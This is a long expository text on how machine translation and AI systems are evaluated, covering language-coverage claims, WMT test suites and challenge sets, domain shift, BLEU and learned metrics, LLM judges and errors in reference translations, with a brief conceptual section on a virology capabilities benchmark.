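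Some of the benchmark's translations are also doubtful. Annotators for *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) checked the first 50 sentences in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, and found that many fell short of the benchmark's own quality standard.

A language's inclusion on the NLLB list is little indication of translation quality. WMT25 included one of the smaller NLLB models, which scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri, where the human translation scored 92.6. In Icelandic it scored 24.1 and the human translation 87.5. The model was three years old by then and the documents were hard, so these scores don't fairly test Meta's 2022 claim. But the list gave users no reason to expect such different results in the two languages.

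Meta's later Omnilingual MT project raised the number to more than 1,600 languages. For closer testing, Meta built a new benchmark, BOUQuET, from texts first written in eight languages other than English, but it covers far fewer than 1,600 languages. For many of the rest, the Bible is the main text available in translation, and a system that does well on Bible verses may still be useless for a clinic's letters. Meta also made a more modest but more informative claim than "supports 1,600 languages". It reported that older models could often understand a poorly supported language without being able to write it coherently, and that its own models could write coherently in more languages.

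*LingBench++* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on part of FLORES-200, often returned no text for the languages with the least data, such as Tamasheq, Nuer and Kabiyè. An evaluator who leaves these blanks out of the average will report a higher score than one who counts them as zero. A multilingual claim should therefore give, for each language and direction, the number of test items, the number of missing outputs and whether anyone competent read the rest.

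### Challenge sets and test suites

A sample can match the population well and still contain few of the sentences that systems get wrong. Bathala, Shrimal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TACTICS* that the contents of WMT and FLORES depend on where the texts came from and are not guaranteed to include the phenomena on which systems differ. Challenge sets address this by deliberately collecting examples of a particular difficulty.

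At WMT, outside researchers contribute challenge sets called test suites. They send in source texts, which the organisers combine with the general test set before developers translate everything (WMT26, 2026). The organisers then return the translations of these texts to the researchers, who evaluate them by whatever method they like. The organisers argue that without test suites, serious flaws can get "hidden in the average".

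The six test suites in 2025 contained 72,449 passages, far more than the main test sets. One team wrote 465 items covering 55 linguistic phenomena to test English-to-Russian translation, and found that even the best systems copied English word order and translated set phrases too literally, as beginners do. SportsEval tested the translation of English sports writing into Icelandic. Its 300 passages contained 971 uses of specialist terms, which systems struggled to translate. Machine Translate lists eight papers on test suites in the 2026 programme, on subjects including Korean games, legal terms in different varieties of German, and models that refuse to translate.

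An average score can hide biases that vary by category, as GENDER1PERSON shows. In this test, systems translated 1,000 English product reviews into Russian and Serbian, where the grammar often reveals whether the writer is a man or a woman. A score of 100 means that every translation is masculine, and −100 that every one is feminine. Most systems produced more masculine translations than feminine ones. For each language, seven systems had nearly balanced scores, between −10 and 10, while favouring the masculine for some product categories and the feminine for others.

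Test suites can also change which system a buyer chooses. A commercial service listed in the results as ONLINE-G scored too low on automatic metrics for people to rate its Icelandic translations in the general task. Yet it came first on a suite of terms from European Economic Area legislation and thirty-first on informal Reddit posts. A law office that relied on the general ranking would have overlooked it.

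For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked contributors to find inputs that current systems mistranslate, and collected 3,456 examples. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" with a feminine Czech word, although the sentence makes clear that they are men.

Contributors supply a correct translation and write rules that describe the likely mistakes. A language model checks the output of up to ten systems against the rules. The organisers accept an example only if the human translation passes and no more than two systems do. A second contributor then checks that the example is fair.

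On a subset of 911 examples, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 44%, while the human translations passed 99%. The organisers had already rejected examples that most systems could handle and any that the human translation failed, so neither figure estimates how often machines or people translate correctly.

The gap is much smaller under a more ordinary test. When 22 raters scored a sample of the translations without seeing the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. After the raters had read the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. The rules drew attention to real mistakes that raters had missed or considered minor, but they also gave one chosen difficulty more weight than an ordinary reader might, so the second pair of scores is not simply more accurate.

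The benchmark covers 109 languages, and 31 of them have only one example each. One example can show that a system makes a particular mistake in a language, but it is almost no evidence of how well the system translates that language in general. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and recommend that anyone reporting a score name the subset and the model that checked the rules.

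To estimate how common a failure is in use, testers need to know how often the difficulty occurs in the population and how often the system fails when it does. If a construction appears in one sentence in 2,000 and the system gets it wrong 90% of the time, it will cause an error in about one sentence in 2,200. A test suite can supply the failure rate if its examples are typical of the difficulty and were not selected because systems had failed on them. The frequency has to come from a sample of ordinary texts. A rare error may still matter a great deal, for example if it reverses a dosage instruction, and a single instance refutes a claim that the system never makes it.

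### Troubleshooting virology experiments

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often resemble challenge sets because they focus on difficult parts of a larger activity. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, using both text and images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%.

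This is strong evidence that o3 could answer hard troubleshooting questions better than most experts under those conditions. But dangerous biological work would also require planning, materials, manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. In the test, somebody has already noticed the problem and described it accurately, whereas a novice might fail to do either.

How much the score matters depends on which steps would otherwise stop a novice. Suppose a project requires several independent steps, and a model raises the chance of getting through one of them from 40% to 80%. This doubles the chance of completing the project. But if the novice has only a 1% chance of getting through another step, the overall chance stays below 1%. The test could also understate the danger, because a real user can ask follow-up questions and send new pictures as the work proceeds.

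The comparison with translation is limited here because every passage in WMT25 was a complete, if small, piece of translation, even though the test left out medicine and law, while a set of troubleshooting questions contains no complete instance of the activity people are worried about. Adding more questions of the same kind would measure troubleshooting more precisely but leave the other steps untested. To draw conclusions about the whole activity, evaluators need separate evidence on those steps, or a harmless task that includes them all.

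## Testing outside the domain the system was measured in

Even a well-chosen test set leaves out some kinds of text that users will eventually give the system. Researchers use the term domain shift when the texts a system receives in use differ in topic, style or source from those used to build or test it.

### Why quality falls, and why readers miss it

If a system is trained on news, its training data lacks many of the terms in a drug leaflet. Other words appear in that data only in the wrong sense. In a contract, for example, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange rather than thoughtfulness. Style also causes trouble, because a system trained mostly on long formal sentences has had few examples of text messages to learn from.

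Fluent output can hide a translation system's errors outside the domain it was measured in. A neural system produces its translation one word at a time, based on both the source text and the words it has already produced. When the source is unfamiliar, the system can still continue in the style of its training texts. The result reads well, so someone who doesn't know the source language can't tell that it is wrong.

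*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, 2017) reports how much translation quality drops when a system is tested outside its training domain. Koehn and Knowles trained five German-to-English neural systems on one domain each, trained a sixth on all the data, and tested every system on all five domains. The table gives their BLEU scores.

| Trained on | Law | Medicine | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
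|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| IT | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

Scores are safest to compare within a column, because BLEU tends to run higher on some kinds of text than on others. On legal texts, the system trained on law scored 31.1 and the one trained on medicine scored 3.9. An older statistical system trained on the same medical texts also did badly, though it scored higher, at 10.2.

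Koehn and Knowles also gave each system the German for "Look around you". The neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on medicine produced what looks like the title of a work programme for 2002. The statistical system trained on medicine wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but any reader can see that the translation failed.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich found the same contrast in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Outside the training domain, translations from statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but read badly, while those from neural systems mostly read well but lost the meaning. The neural systems often invented content unrelated to the source, which researchers call hallucination. The team tried several remedies, which raised BLEU scores but made the translations only slightly more faithful.

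Training on all five domains appears to be a better remedy. The system trained this way, shown in the last row of the table, came close to the specialist systems or beat them in every domain except IT. Large language models extend this approach to far more varied text.

### Where language models stand

*How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 15 domains, including the five in the table. One of the seven, DeepSeek-V3, also marked the errors in the translations, which the researchers converted into penalty points. For German to English, the models averaged between 3.57 and 4.00 points, and no model did very badly in any domain. But their ranking changed from one domain to the next. OpenAI's o3-mini was 0.25 points behind the best model on IT texts and 1.04 behind on law. The smallest differences deserve little trust because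 DeepSeek-V3 was scoring its own translations too.

By November 2026 the strongest models' scores varied very little between domains on ordinary text. *Hy-MT3* reports results on 5,000 real-world samples divided equally among ten domains. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores ranged from 91.3 to 93.7, with its highest score in law. Gemma4-E2B, a much smaller model running without reasoning, ranged from 68.4 in sport to 81.3 in law. Tencent built this benchmark and used two language models to score it, so an independent test would be welcome. Even so, the 2017 grid is no longer a good reason to expect a leading system to fail on legal text.

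A system can score high on average and still make many mistakes. Tencent's own largest model averaged 91.3 on these samples, yet the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of them.

Some of the differences between domains reappear when the texts are harder. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems in both directions on 10,000 difficult Chinese–English sentence pairs they had collected from 12 domains. The systems averaged 92.0 out of 100 on finance and 75.7 on history, where the texts are full of old official titles and names. The gap partly reflects how hard the chosen sentences were, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AI model that selected the difficult sentences, also rated the history sentences the hardest to translate.

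The education results show how fluency can hide errors. The systems averaged 90.3 for quality, but used the expected translation of a specialist term only 49.5% of the time. The share of terms translated correctly must be somewhat higher, because the count gives no credit for correct synonyms. Still, a teacher who needs the official term for a qualification could not tell from the quality score whether the translation uses it.

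Both benchmarks rely on automatic judges. Learned metrics can also become less reliable in new domains, so human ratings are valuable. WMT25 has them for four domains in most languages. The table shows some of the scores for translation from English.

| Into | Translator | Fiction | News | Social media | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | Human | 96.8 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 83.1 |
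| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 78.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| Estonian | GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| Estonian | ONLINE-B | 80.3 | 52.6 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 60.6 |

In Kocmi and colleagues' Estonian results, Gemini, the best system overall, did only slightly better on fiction (72.3) than on speech (71.0). Their summary of the top-performing system in each domain lists 96.8 for fiction and 71.0 for speech, but the 96.8 belongs to the human translator, so the difference of nearly 26 points is not a fall in one system's score.

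Fiction may have seemed the easiest domain because its texts had not been selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that loses the author's voice. The evidence that fiction is easiest looks even weaker within a single system. Gemini averaged 87.4 on fiction and 87.2 on social media across the 11 languages, excluding Maasai, for which annotators used ESA to rate translations from English. It averaged 81.6 on speech, perhaps because the automatic transcripts supplied to the systems contained errors.

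The ranking of the systems also changes. ONLINE-B, a commercial service, was the best system on Estonian fiction but scored 25.5 points below Gemini on news. However, all the fiction came from one amateur story, which is too little evidence for a publisher to choose a service for translating novels.

Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme case. Gemini beat every other system and the human translator on fiction, social media and speech, but scored 0.9 on news. Kocmi and colleagues don't explain that score. Arabic newspapers normally use Modern Standard Arabic, so Gemini may have switched to it for the news texts. It ranked fourth overall with a score of 60.6, which doesn't resemble its performance in any of the four domains.

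Another WMT25 task shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a fall in quality. In *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave systems dictionaries of specialist terms to use. In the first track, systems translated single sentences from software documentation, each with a dictionary that usually contained one or two terms. In the second, they translated chapters of up to 2,000 English words from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports, with up to 1,000 terms.

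The best systems used nearly all the terms correctly in the software sentences, but the organisers concluded that translation of the financial documents still falls short. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to the subject, because the length of the texts, the languages and the size of the dictionary also changed. The scoring changed too, from checking whether each term appeared at all in a sentence to counting every repetition in a document. Testing single sentences from the same financial reports would help separate the effect of subject from that of length.

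### Holding out whole domains

To find out how well a system handles domain shift, developers should keep entire domains out of its development. If they instead split a set of contracts at random, clauses from the same law firm will end up in both the training and the test material, and the score will measure only how well the system handles contracts like those it was trained on.

In *Translation with Thought* (2026), researchers trained a model to reason about translations in domains including law, science, IT and medicine. They tested it on those domains and, separately, on others such as conversation, online shopping and social media. This excludes the second group only from the final stage of training, since the language model they started from had probably already been trained on a lot of online conversation.

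A test set can also be new without covering a new domain. *North Small Translate* (2026), the report on Cohere's translation model, uses the WMT26 texts because they came out after the developers finished the model. This is a sensible precaution against testing the model on texts it has already seen. But anyone who follows WMT knows roughly what kinds of text to expect and can prepare a system for them.

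Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure that any domain is new to it. They can still measure how much its quality changes between the published test and their own use. A hospital considering a system because of its WMT score could have it translate 100 of the hospital's own letters and ask a bilingual clinician to rate the results on the scale WMT used. A much lower score would matter to the hospital whether or not the training data caused it.

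Testers should report a system's score in its worst domain as well as its mean across domains. In Egyptian Arabic, a reader who saw only the means would choose GPT-4.1 for everything, even though Gemini did better in every domain except news.

A system's worst domain score is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a system is equally good in ten domains, with a true score of 85 in each, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 80.4, or 1.54 standard errors below the true score. A reader could easily mistake this gap for a real weakness. Testing the worst domain again with new texts and reporting the second score corrects for this.

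Testers should also check separately whether systems' scores and their rankings carry over to a new domain, since one can do so without the other. A buyer needs the score to know whether a translation will be good enough. The ranking only helps with choosing between systems.

Li and colleagues compared systems' scores on HardMTBench with their scores on FLORES-200, the test set of sentences from Wikimedia sites. For translation from Chinese into English, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9 on FLORES-200 and 91.4 on HardMTBench, while Tencent's small Hy-MT2-1.8B scored 90.6 and 78.2. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead, and its lead grew from about 4 points to about 13. Subtracting a fixed amount from the FLORES-200 scores would therefore not have predicted both HardMTBench scores.

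Li and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical orders. The correlation between the two benchmarks, averaged over both directions, was 0.88. Much of that agreement comes from weak systems that finish near the bottom of every test. For English into Chinese alone, the published scores give a correlation of 0.78 for all 22 systems but only 0.36 for the ten that did best on FLORES-200. Less than a point separated those ten on FLORES-200, so their order there meant little.

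A buyer choosing between good systems could therefore pick the wrong one. When both models reasoned before translating into Chinese, Gemma4-31B beat the much larger Qwen3.5-397B by 2.1 points on FLORES-200 but lost to it by 3.1 on HardMTBench. *Hy-MT3* offers a plausible explanation for such cases: larger models have more room to store specialist knowledge. A test of general sentences gives them few chances to use it.

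### The case for broad inference

Testing every domain is impossible, and it may also be unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a few general abilities explain all the scores, evaluators could measure those abilities with a modest set of tests and predict the remaining scores. Psychologists reason similarly about intelligence tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines this argument using results from a public leaderboard of language models. The data cover 19 short reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks about looking up attributes in lists and fell to 0.11 between a task about sport and one about working out who is lying.

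Part of this agreement comes from size, since bigger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), the average correlation fell to 0.48. That is still substantial, so it still supports the case for shared abilities.

Kearns then tried to estimate the abilities themselves, building on a standard formula from educational testing. The formula gives the expected score as c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), where θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and c is the score a model would get by guessing. With four answer choices, c is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 62.5%. Kearns allows several abilities instead of one, and lets each depend partly on the model's size.

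A conventional analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Most of this change seems to come from the curved formula, because an analysis in the thesis that used the formula but left out size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. That casts doubt on Kearns's argument that the single factor was largely a stand-in for size and disappears when size is separated from ability. Either way, "general ability" looks less like a single quantity once the analysis allows for guessing and for scores that level off near the top.

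In the most relevant experiment, Kearns set aside one task at a time and tried to predict the highest 20% of scores on it. Kearns estimated every model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it depended on those abilities. Kearns reports that this worked better than observational scaling laws, an earlier approach that also predicts scores on new tasks from a summary of benchmark results.

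This is good evidence that evaluators can forecast how a stronger model will do on a task that many weaker models have already attempted. It is much weaker evidence about a new domain, where there may be no earlier scores. All 19 tasks are also short written puzzles, so predicting results on one from the other 18 is more like moving a translation system to another newspaper than moving it from news to medicine. A correlation between tasks also doesn't determine how high the scores will be, since two tests can rank models identically even if every model scores above 90 on the first and below 20 on the second.

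METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a wider comparison in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen.

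Applying the software result to office work on a screen would have given a badly wrong estimate of the level but a roughly correct one of the trend, since METR found that horizons for computer use were growing at a similar rate. But Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, while horizons in the first group were doubling every two to six months. This comparison is rougher than one between translation domains, because translation domains share a task and a rating scale, and because METR had to estimate human working times for some of the benchmarks.

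For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Leading models were already doing very well in mathematics contests and science exams by then, so those scores were a poor guide to how much freelance work the agents could do.

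Only about a year later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. So people who took the 2.5% as proof that benchmark progress would not carry over to real work were also wrong. The 41.3% is an average over very different trades, however, so a client who needs a video edited would need the success rate on video.

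## Checking that an automatic metric measures quality

Developers of machine translation systems may try dozens of changes in a week, more than human raters could keep up with, so they score most of their experiments with an automatic metric. A higher score doesn't always mean a better translation, so researchers compare a metric's scores with people's ratings to find out how far they can trust it. They call this comparison meta-evaluation.

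### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM designed BLEU for this everyday testing, and Papineni (2002) described it as "cheap, fast, and good". BLEU counts sequences of n words, called n-grams, and can use more than one reference translation.

BLEU calculates precision separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, called n-grams. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, an output that repeated "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision if the reference contained "the" even once.

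Suppose the reference is "the drug did not improve the patient's symptoms" and a system writes "the drug did improve the patient's symptoms".

| Length | n-grams in the output | Found in the reference | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 7 | None |
| 2 words | 6 | 5 | "did improve" |
| 3 words | 5 | 3 | "drug did improve", "did improve the" |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | All except "improve the patient's symptoms" |

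BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Here that is (7/7 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.595.

Precision alone would reward systems for leaving things out. The fragment "improve the patient's symptoms" has perfect precision at every n-gram length. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when c is no greater than r, and 1 when the output is longer. For a seven-word output and an eight-word reference, the penalty is about 0.867, so the final score is 0.515, usually written as 51.5. The four-word fragment scores 36.8.

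An output that would lead a doctor to believe the drug worked, when it didn't, therefore scores 51.5. "The medicine brought the patient no relief" has the right meaning but scores 0. The only word it shares with the reference is "the", so its precision for longer n-grams is zero, which makes the product zero. Many programs use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values, but the score would still be far below 51.5.

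With a second reference, the wrong output still scores higher than the correct one. If the translator also supplies "the medicine gave the patient no relief", the correct output's score rises to 48.9. The wrong output's score also rises, to 59.5, because that output is exactly as long as the new reference and no longer incurs a length penalty.

BLEU is also insensitive to many changes in word order. "Improve the patient's symptoms the drug did" scores 51.5 as well. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) counts the possible rearrangements. If an output is cut wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference, the pieces can be shuffled without losing any matches. With k words and b matching pairs of neighbours, there are (k − b)! possible orders. One real output with 18 words and punctuation marks had 40,320 possible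 orders, nearly all of them gibberish.

BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, but that only reduces the effect of occasional chance mismatches with the translator's wording. A system that regularly chooses different words from the translator's will keep losing points, and a larger test set doesn't correct this.

### Comparing BLEU with human ratings

In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared seven sets of Arabic-to-English translations, and the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for. For adequacy ratings, R² was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the entry that the judges ranked first.

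That entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic chose between machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Callison-Burch wrote the entry's system description, and so had some interest in showing that BLEU undervalued it. The other six entries were statistical systems trained on the same data, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. The 0.87 therefore shows only that BLEU could rank six very similar systems.

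The team then compared translations made without human help, from Systran, a commercial system based on handwritten rules, and two statistical systems, one of which they had deliberately weakened by training it on a sixty-fourth of the data. The weakened system still had a slightly higher BLEU score than Systran, but three judges who rated 300 sentences from each system rated Systran far better than its BLEU score suggested. The statistical systems had an advantage here because their training data came from the same parliamentary debates as the test, which taught them the expected phrasing. This situation is common, and BLEU cannot distinguish familiar phrasing from good translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, and advised against using it to compare systems that work in very different ways.

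Researchers nevertheless kept using BLEU for all kinds of comparison, partly because its correlation with human ratings looked high. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and one terrible system can inflate it. Suppose people give four systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, while a metric gives them 33, 32, 31 and 30. The metric ranks the systems in reverse order, and the correlation is −1. If a fifth system gets 40 from people and 10 from the metric, the correlation jumps to 0.98, although the metric still ranks every pair among the original four incorrectly.

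Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in the WMT results for 2019. For English to German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 across all 22 systems but 0.81 without the two worst. Removing the same two systems lowered the correlation of another metric, YiSi-2, from 0.92 to −0.01. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati to English, removing one system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

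Their method for finding outliers uses medians, because a very bad system would distort an average. They divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of all those distances, and drop any system with a result above 2.5. In the example with five systems, the result is 27.6 for the bad system and no more than 1.4 for the others.

Correlation also doesn't directly show whether a new system is better than the old one, which is what developers usually want to know. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used 2.3 million ratings that Microsoft had collected for 4,380 systems to count how often a metric gave the higher score to the system that people preferred. The table includes chrF, which works like BLEU but counts runs of characters instead of words, so it can give partial credit for a word with the wrong ending.

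| Metric | All 3,344 pairs of systems | 1,717 pairs with a significant difference in human ratings | 78 of those pairs, on parliamentary discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 61.5% |

Random guessing would get 50%. In the other 1,627 pairs, where the human ratings showed no significant difference, the rates of agreement with the human ranking work out to about 70% for COMET and 60% for BLEU. Some of those disagreements must come from the ratings, since the order of two nearly equal systems is partly chance.

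Microsoft's records also suggest that developers had rejected better systems because of their BLEU scores. When Kocmi and colleagues compared Microsoft's models with other companies' systems, BLEU agreed with human raters on 90.7% of pairs and COMET on 98.4%. For pairs of Microsoft's own successive models, BLEU agreed on 99.4%, more than any other metric. This is probably because developers had used BLEU to decide which models to send to raters. If a better model had a lower BLEU score, nobody rated it, and the mistake never entered the records. The evidence is indirect, because these pairs may have been easy to rank. Nearly every other metric also did very well on them. Proof would require human ratings of the rejected models.

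### Learned metrics and language-model judges

Developers of a learned metric start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text in many languages. In COMET, this model converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The developers then train the network on thousands of past translations with human ratings until its predictions come close to those ratings. "No relief" and "did not improve" have similar representations, so the metric can give credit for a paraphrase that BLEU would miss.

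The training data also limits the metric. Most of the ratings came from earlier WMT campaigns, and researchers then tested the metrics on the next campaign's similar texts. In 2024 Vilém Zouhar and others had experts mark errors in biomedical translations for 11 language pairs. Learned metrics lost more of their agreement with people in this new domain than metrics that count matching words did. In the table's parliamentary results, however, COMET held up while BLEU and chrF did badly. Parliamentary debate is much closer to news than biomedical writing is, so the two results can both be right. The biomedical result matters more to a buyer of medical translation.

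More recently, evaluators have used general-purpose language models to judge translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference did better on single passages. WMT (2026) put particular emphasis on judging translations in context in its next contest for automatic evaluation systems. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the results, averaged over eight translation directions.

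| Evaluator | Type | Ranking systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language-model judge, no reference | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Language-model judge, no reference | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | Learned metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned metric | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

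The first column of scores uses soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the organisers run one significance test on the human ratings and another on the metric's scores. They subtract the difference between the two p-values from 1, then average the results across all pairs. A metric therefore loses points when its scores give strong evidence of a difference between two systems but the human ratings give only weak evidence. The second column shows how well the gap between the metric's scores for two translations of the same passage correlates with the gap between their human ratings.

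The language models did best on both measures, so they no longer showed the previous year's weakness on single passages, at least in these translation directions. More surprisingly, chrF ranked systems better than COMET22 did, although COMET had clearly beaten it in 2021. The formula for chrF has not changed since then, but the languages and systems tested have. COMET22 was trained on the mistakes of older systems, and some developers now train their systems to score well on learned metrics. The averages don't show which of these matters most. A metric that matched human judgments well in 2021 may not match them for the systems of 2026.

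Language-model judges also have weaknesses. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave four models the same instructions as human annotators and compared the errors they marked using the F1 score, which is 1 when two annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 when they have none in common. For major errors, the score was 0.45 between two people and 0.43 between the best model and people. For minor errors, the figures were 0.33 and 0.17. Strong systems now differ mostly in their minor errors, so developers most need judges to be reliable on those. The four models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, were older than the leaders at WMT26, and newer ones may do better. Almaghout and colleagues also found that the models often failed to notice a translation into the wrong language variety, the mistake behind many of the low scores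 for Egyptian Arabic in 2025.

### When the reference is wrong

A metric that uses a reference depends on the reference being correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human references in three years of WMT campaigns and found that annotators had marked errors in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the language pair. In all three pairs from 2024, the best system scored higher than the human translation.

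To measure how reference errors affect metrics, Kim and colleagues added errors to the references and left the systems' outputs unchanged. They used 705 segments in each of three directions, from English into German, Chinese and Korean, and seven kinds of error, including typing mistakes, reversed negations and swapped names. An error in the reference should not raise an output's score. Three of the eight metrics use no reference, so the errors could not affect them. The table shows how wrong names in the references affected the other five.

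| Metric | Segments where the score rose | Pairs of systems that changed order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | 65% | 4 to 5 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 27% | 2 to 3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 1 to 3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name, but their chrF result is hard to believe. If the output has the right name and the reference has a wrong one, they share fewer characters, so the score should fall slightly. Instead it rose by 43 points on average. It rose most (49 points) where the fewest names had changed, and least (33 points) where the most had. This pattern would make sense if the rest of the wording in the altered references happened to be closer to the outputs, and each wrong name then lowered the score a little. Reversing negations lowered chrF by about 5 points, as expected. Until someone compares the altered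 references with the originals word by word, the eight reversals are poor evidence about names.

When Kim and colleagues replaced each reference with a translation into a third language, chrF scores collapsed but scores from MetricX, a learned metric, hardly moved. They count this as a failure of MetricX, though it is at least partly a strength, because a correct Spanish translation still contains the meaning a German output should have. But it also means users could fail to notice that a reference file is in the wrong language.

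Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a score from a metric that uses no reference alongside a score from one that does. A large gap between the two scores was a fairly good sign that the references contained untranslated passages or sentences from the wrong place. With XCOMET, the gap was no better than chance at identifying swapped names, so someone still has to check the names and numbers in the references by hand.

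### How to test a metric before relying on it

Suppose a hospital wants to use a metric to choose a system for translating discharge letters. It should start with systems it might buy, because including very bad ones can make the metric look better than it is. Bilingual clinicians then rate every system's translations of the same letters, without knowing which system produced which. The raters need to be skilled, because when professional translators re-examined WMT outputs in 2021, they disagreed with some of the crowd workers' earlier ratings.

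The hospital can then count the pairs of systems that the metric and the clinicians rank in the same order. Six systems make only 15 pairs, and the pairs share systems, so agreement on 13 of them is weaker evidence than 13 successes in 15 independent trials. Plotting the two sets of scores against each other, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, also helps, because very different patterns of error can produce the same correlation.

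If the hospital also wants the metric to flag dangerous letters, it has to test separately how well the metric works on single passages. At WMT26, chrF was quite good at ranking systems but much worse at identifying the better of two translations of a passage. Such a metric could help the hospital choose a system and still fail to flag a reversed dosage instruction.

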